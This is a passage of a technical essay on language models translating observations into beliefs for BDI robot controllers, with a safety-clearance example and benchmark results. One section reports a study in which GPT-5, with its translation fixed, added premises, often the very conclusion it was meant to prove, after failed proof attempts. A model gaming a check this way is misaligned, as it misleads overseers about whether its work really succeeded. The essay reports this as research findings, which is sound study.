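Taking the vocabulary from the guards makes some omissions less likely. If a guard mentions `person(cell)`, the translator can use that name and is less likely to write `human(cell)` instead. If no literal is close enough to the message, ChatBDI replies that it has not understood. A worker who types "a cart has rolled into the cell" might therefore discover that the agent has no predicate for carts, which a camera program would not reveal.

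The translation is still unreliable. Gatti and colleagues tested several models that can run on a laptop, using sentences from ten domains. On average, ChatBDI found the right literal for 82.9 per cent of sentences and the right type of message for 63.6 per cent. The content matched the expected answer exactly in only 25.2 per cent of cases, or 45 per cent with the best model. Gatti and colleagues point out that some mismatches involve only capital letters or quotation marks, which a simple program could correct. Without that correction, even these mismatches can hide a hazard, because `person("cell")` does not match a guard that tests for `person(cell)`. ChatBDI can also hide a hazard by mistaking a statement for a question, because the agent then looks for an answer and adds no belief.

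Jason keeps a translated message like any other, so the message can also remain after the situation it describes has changed. If a worker types "the cell is empty" at 9:00, the arm may still be acting on that clearance in the afternoon.

Other systems give the language model a smaller or different role. According to Gatti and colleagues, a system by Frering and others combines Jason with GPT-4o but interprets only one command, which sends a robot to a place. In *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, Gatti connects ChatBDI to VEsNA, a framework that gives Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds.

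*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) introduced NatBDI, which uses sentences instead of predicates. It splits a description of the agent's surroundings into sentences and stores these as beliefs, overwriting the old ones after each action. A guard is also a list of sentences, such as "you are in the kitchen" and "you see the cupboard closed". A language model compares every guard sentence with every belief. Such models normally distinguish whether the belief implies the guard sentence, contradicts it or does neither. NatBDI treats the last two cases alike, which Ichida and colleagues describe as a closed-world assumption.

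In NatBDI this assumption is fairly harmless, because its guards join sentences with "and" and have no "not" that could succeed by default. A guard for the arm would need a sentence such as "nobody is in the cell". Beliefs that don't mention people should not imply that sentence, so it works as a clearance guard. The language model may still misjudge what the beliefs imply. The best of the three models that Ichida and colleagues used was right on 90.8 per cent of a standard test set.

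NatBDI's fallback after a guard fails is more worrying. If no plan applies, the agent passes control to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which picks one action at a time. Ichida and colleagues tested the agent in a text game about school science, where trying something is better than doing nothing. In the cell, a missing clearance would keep the arm's plan from running, but the trained policy might move the arm anyway.

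Few agents yet get their facts this way. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on machine learning in BDI-like agents and found that 50 used language models, but very few concerned sensing. Frameworks for connecting advanced learned sensing to languages such as Jason were "entirely missing". *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language-model calls to the ASTRA agent toolkit, also notes that there has been little work of this kind. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), about an agent for training child-helpline staff, warns that language models are not explicitly trained to turn input into structured mental states. It recommends combining them with a BDI system instead of using them to replace one.

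### How often do translations leave something out?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a language model omits a hazard when it fills an agent's belief base. The closest research is on logic puzzles, and its headline figures measure other things.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 reasoning problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and then prove or refute a conclusion. When a model did both steps in one pass, Lean accepted between 87 and 99 per cent of its output, depending on the model and the instructions. Lean checked that the proofs followed from the translated premises, but not that those premises matched the English.

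The same paper's classification of translation errors includes two kinds of omission. A translator may leave out a premise, as with Marek, or drop a condition from a rule, turning "every P is Q" into "everything is Q". The second kind could be even worse for the arm. If "the arm may run when the cell is clear" becomes `run(arm).`, the program allows the arm to run even when accurate sensors show that the cell is occupied.

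In the one-pass runs, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically distorted translations to make a proof work. The models usually reported failure instead. Another language model examined 124 wrong answers and rated the translations behind 95 of them as faithful. But this check covered only answers already known to be wrong, and it could miss errors. For example, it did not flag DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

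The results changed when Kim and colleagues separated the two tasks, fixing the translation before the model began the proof. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the added premise was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. These additions tended to follow failed attempts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it had mistranslated some premises in the first stage, and comparing the stages could not reveal those errors.

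For a clearance guard, the equivalent of GPT-5's additions would be a translator that has been told the arm is waiting for `clear(cell)` and eventually writes it. A cautious designer would therefore not tell the translator which fact the plan needs, or ask it to try again because the guard failed. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well translate better, but a higher rate of accepted proofs would not show that they do.

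### Do models follow the rule for missing facts?

Some controllers leave more to the language model, including how to interpret a missing fact. Researchers have tested how models handle this since 2020, when Peter Clark (not the Keith Clark of negation as failure) and colleagues introduced RuleTaker. Its models read short sets of facts and rules in English and judged whether a statement was true, with anything unprovable counting as false. ProofWriter, which followed soon after, labelled its rule sets under both the closed-world and the open-world reading, with "unknown" as a third answer under the open-world reading.

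ClosureBench tests whether a model can switch between readings when told to. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios in eight domains, including hospital access and robotics. Each scenario appears with the same facts and rules under three prescribed readings, for 960 test items: the open-world assumption, the closed-world assumption, and local closure with a list of complete predicates. The right answer depends on the reading in 192 *core* scenarios. In the other 128, the answer follows from a rule or an explicit negative and stays the same.

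The researchers ran six models three times each, and the table gives average percentages. "Core switch" is the share of core scenarios for which a model answered all three versions correctly. The last two columns show how often the model was wrong about missing facts under local closure.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch | Wrong when the predicate was complete | Wrong when it was open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
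| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 43.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 37.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 95.5 | 47.6 |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because a program that ignored the instructions and always used the same reading would score 70 per cent overall, barely less than Llama 4 Scout, but 0 per cent on the core switch.

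An error on a complete predicate is over-cautious, because the model answers "unknown" when the record is enough to decide. In an error on an open predicate, the model has usually concluded "false" from a record that may have gaps. If the predicate were `person`, this would be the dangerous mistake. Four of the six models never made it in this test, and the other two made it often.

Three further tests put the same distinction to use. In the action test, the model approves a request, denies it or asks for more information. In the source test, it has one complete source and one partial source, and must name the source it relied on and explain how it treated the missing fact. The update test consists of 100 dialogues in which the list of complete predicates changes twice. The next table shows the errors, again in per cent:

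| Model | Asks when it should deny | Treats a complete source as open | Drops a "false" that still holds | Treats an open source as complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 29.7 |
| Mistral Small | 39.0 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6 | 71.1 | 97.3 | 2.7 |

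Only the last column contains dangerous errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more of them than any other model, although it had made none on open predicates in the basic test. A safety engineer therefore could not rely on a single-source test to choose a model for a controller that combines a complete gate record with a partial camera view.

The update test gave more reassuring results. When a predicate was taken off the complete list, the models almost always went back to answering "unknown". But the prompt announced each change, whereas a controller may get no such notice when somebody slips through the gate.

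Whether an error is dangerous also depends on what the predicate means. In the paper's worked example, a software service has passed its tests, and a rule allows it to go live if it also has approval. The record doesn't mention approval. A model that wrongly treats the record as complete denies the request, which delays the release but doesn't let an unapproved service go live. None of ClosureBench's rules contains a negated condition, so a missing fact can never lead to approval. Because the benchmark has no absence guards, its rates of wrongly closed predicates and sources only suggest how models might behave with one.

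Its other limits make the results hard to apply directly to robots. Every prompt lists the facts and names the complete predicates, so the models never have to find a hazard in ordinary prose. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the items from templates and did not test a system in which one component translates text and another reasons with the result. They also did not include any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

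### The two guards in numbers

Since nobody seems to have measured the relevant rates, all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the arm receives 10,000 requests to run, and somebody is in the cell on 200 of those occasions. For each request, a translator looks at an image and writes `person(cell)`, `clear(cell)` or nothing:

| The translator writes | Person in the cell (200) | Cell empty (9,800) |
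|---|---|---|
| `person(cell)` | 190 | 0 |
| nothing | 8 | 980 |
| `clear(cell)` | 2 | 8,820 |

It omits the person in 10 of 200 cases, or 5 per cent. In 2 of those 10 it also writes a false clearance, a rate of 1 per cent. When the cell is empty, the clearance is missing 10 per cent of the time. The guards then give these results:

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| `not person(cell)` | 10 | 0 |
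| `clear(cell)` | 2 | 980 |

The absence guard allows 10 unsafe runs, all from omissions, and the clearance guard allows 2, both from false clearances. The clearance guard therefore prevents 8 unsafe runs but causes 980 needless stops, more than 120 for each unsafe run prevented.

Most of the needless stops may be avoidable. If the controller requests a second image whenever the translator writes nothing, and mistakes are independent from one image to the next, needless stops fall from 980 to 98, while unsafe runs rise only from 2 to about 2.1. But the controller must not respond to a `person` report by requesting more images until one gives a clearance. If it took five images every time and ran on any clearance among them, the chance of a false clearance would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, which would produce almost ten unsafe runs, about as many as the absence guard.

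Real mistakes are not independent. A pallet that hides a worker in one image probably hides them in the next, so extra images will help less than calculated above. They would help more if the camera could move. Agiollo and Omicini describe work by Silva and colleagues in which a BDI agent adjusts its cameras' positions to see more of its surroundings.

### When the translator writes "no person"

If the translator writes `clear(cell)` whenever it finds no person, it clears every cell for which it previously wrote nothing, 8 of them occupied and 980 empty. The guard `clear(cell)` then gives 10 unsafe runs and no needless stops, the same as the absence guard.

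The translator now applies the closed-world assumption, as the camera software did when it reported `¬person` whenever its detector found nobody. Anyone who reviews the agent's rules and beliefs will see only a fact that looks like an observation.

The output format can cause this mistake even with a careful model. If a form requires `person: true or false` and the shift log contains no mention of anyone, the model can't record that the answer is unknown. It will probably choose "false", since most entries that mention nobody do describe an empty cell. Requiring an explicit value for every hazard therefore helps only if "unknown" is an allowed value.

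### Explicit values and evidence

*Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a robot whose vision-language model has that third option. For each object it detects, the robot asks a model such as GPT-4o questions like "Is the drawer empty?" and uses the answer to mark the predicate as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. In the cell, only "known to be false" for `person` would count as a clearance. NatBDI could make the same distinction without extra computation, because its language model already separates contradiction from "neither" before NatBDI merges them.

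One weakness of this design is that the robot asks only about objects it has detected. If it overlooks a crouching worker, it asks nothing about them and has no answer to mark as unknown. For the arm, a designer should instead have the system ask about each zone, such as whether the whole left half is visible and empty. The list of zones doesn't depend on what the detector finds, so every zone must get an answer.

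The vision-language model can also give a probability for each fact. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses such probabilities to update a robot's beliefs before planning, and proposes that later versions weigh the value of looking again. The arm could then be set to require, say, a 99.9 per cent probability that the cell is empty. This check is only as reliable as the probabilities, and Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident.

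A designer could require the translator to cite evidence for every clearance, such as a sentence in the log or a time-stamped image. For the shift log, `clear(right)` would need an entry recording that the right half is empty. It would not be enough that the log didn't mention the right half. ClosureBench's source test suggests that such citations need checking too. Mistral Medium answered correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, but got the answer, the source and the treatment of the missing fact all correct only 79.3 per cent of the time.

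A second language model could do the checking, and it would probably be better at finding false clearances than omitted people. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether a reviewing model can correct lists of acceptable answers. The reviewer removed wrong entries much more often than it removed entries from correct lists. Its success rate on missing entries was indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate, and it proposed additions to between 54 and 84 per cent of lists that needed none. These rates may not carry over to sensor logs. Still, a reviewer can compare a false `clear(right)` with the log, whereas an omitted `person(right)` leaves it no specific claim to check.
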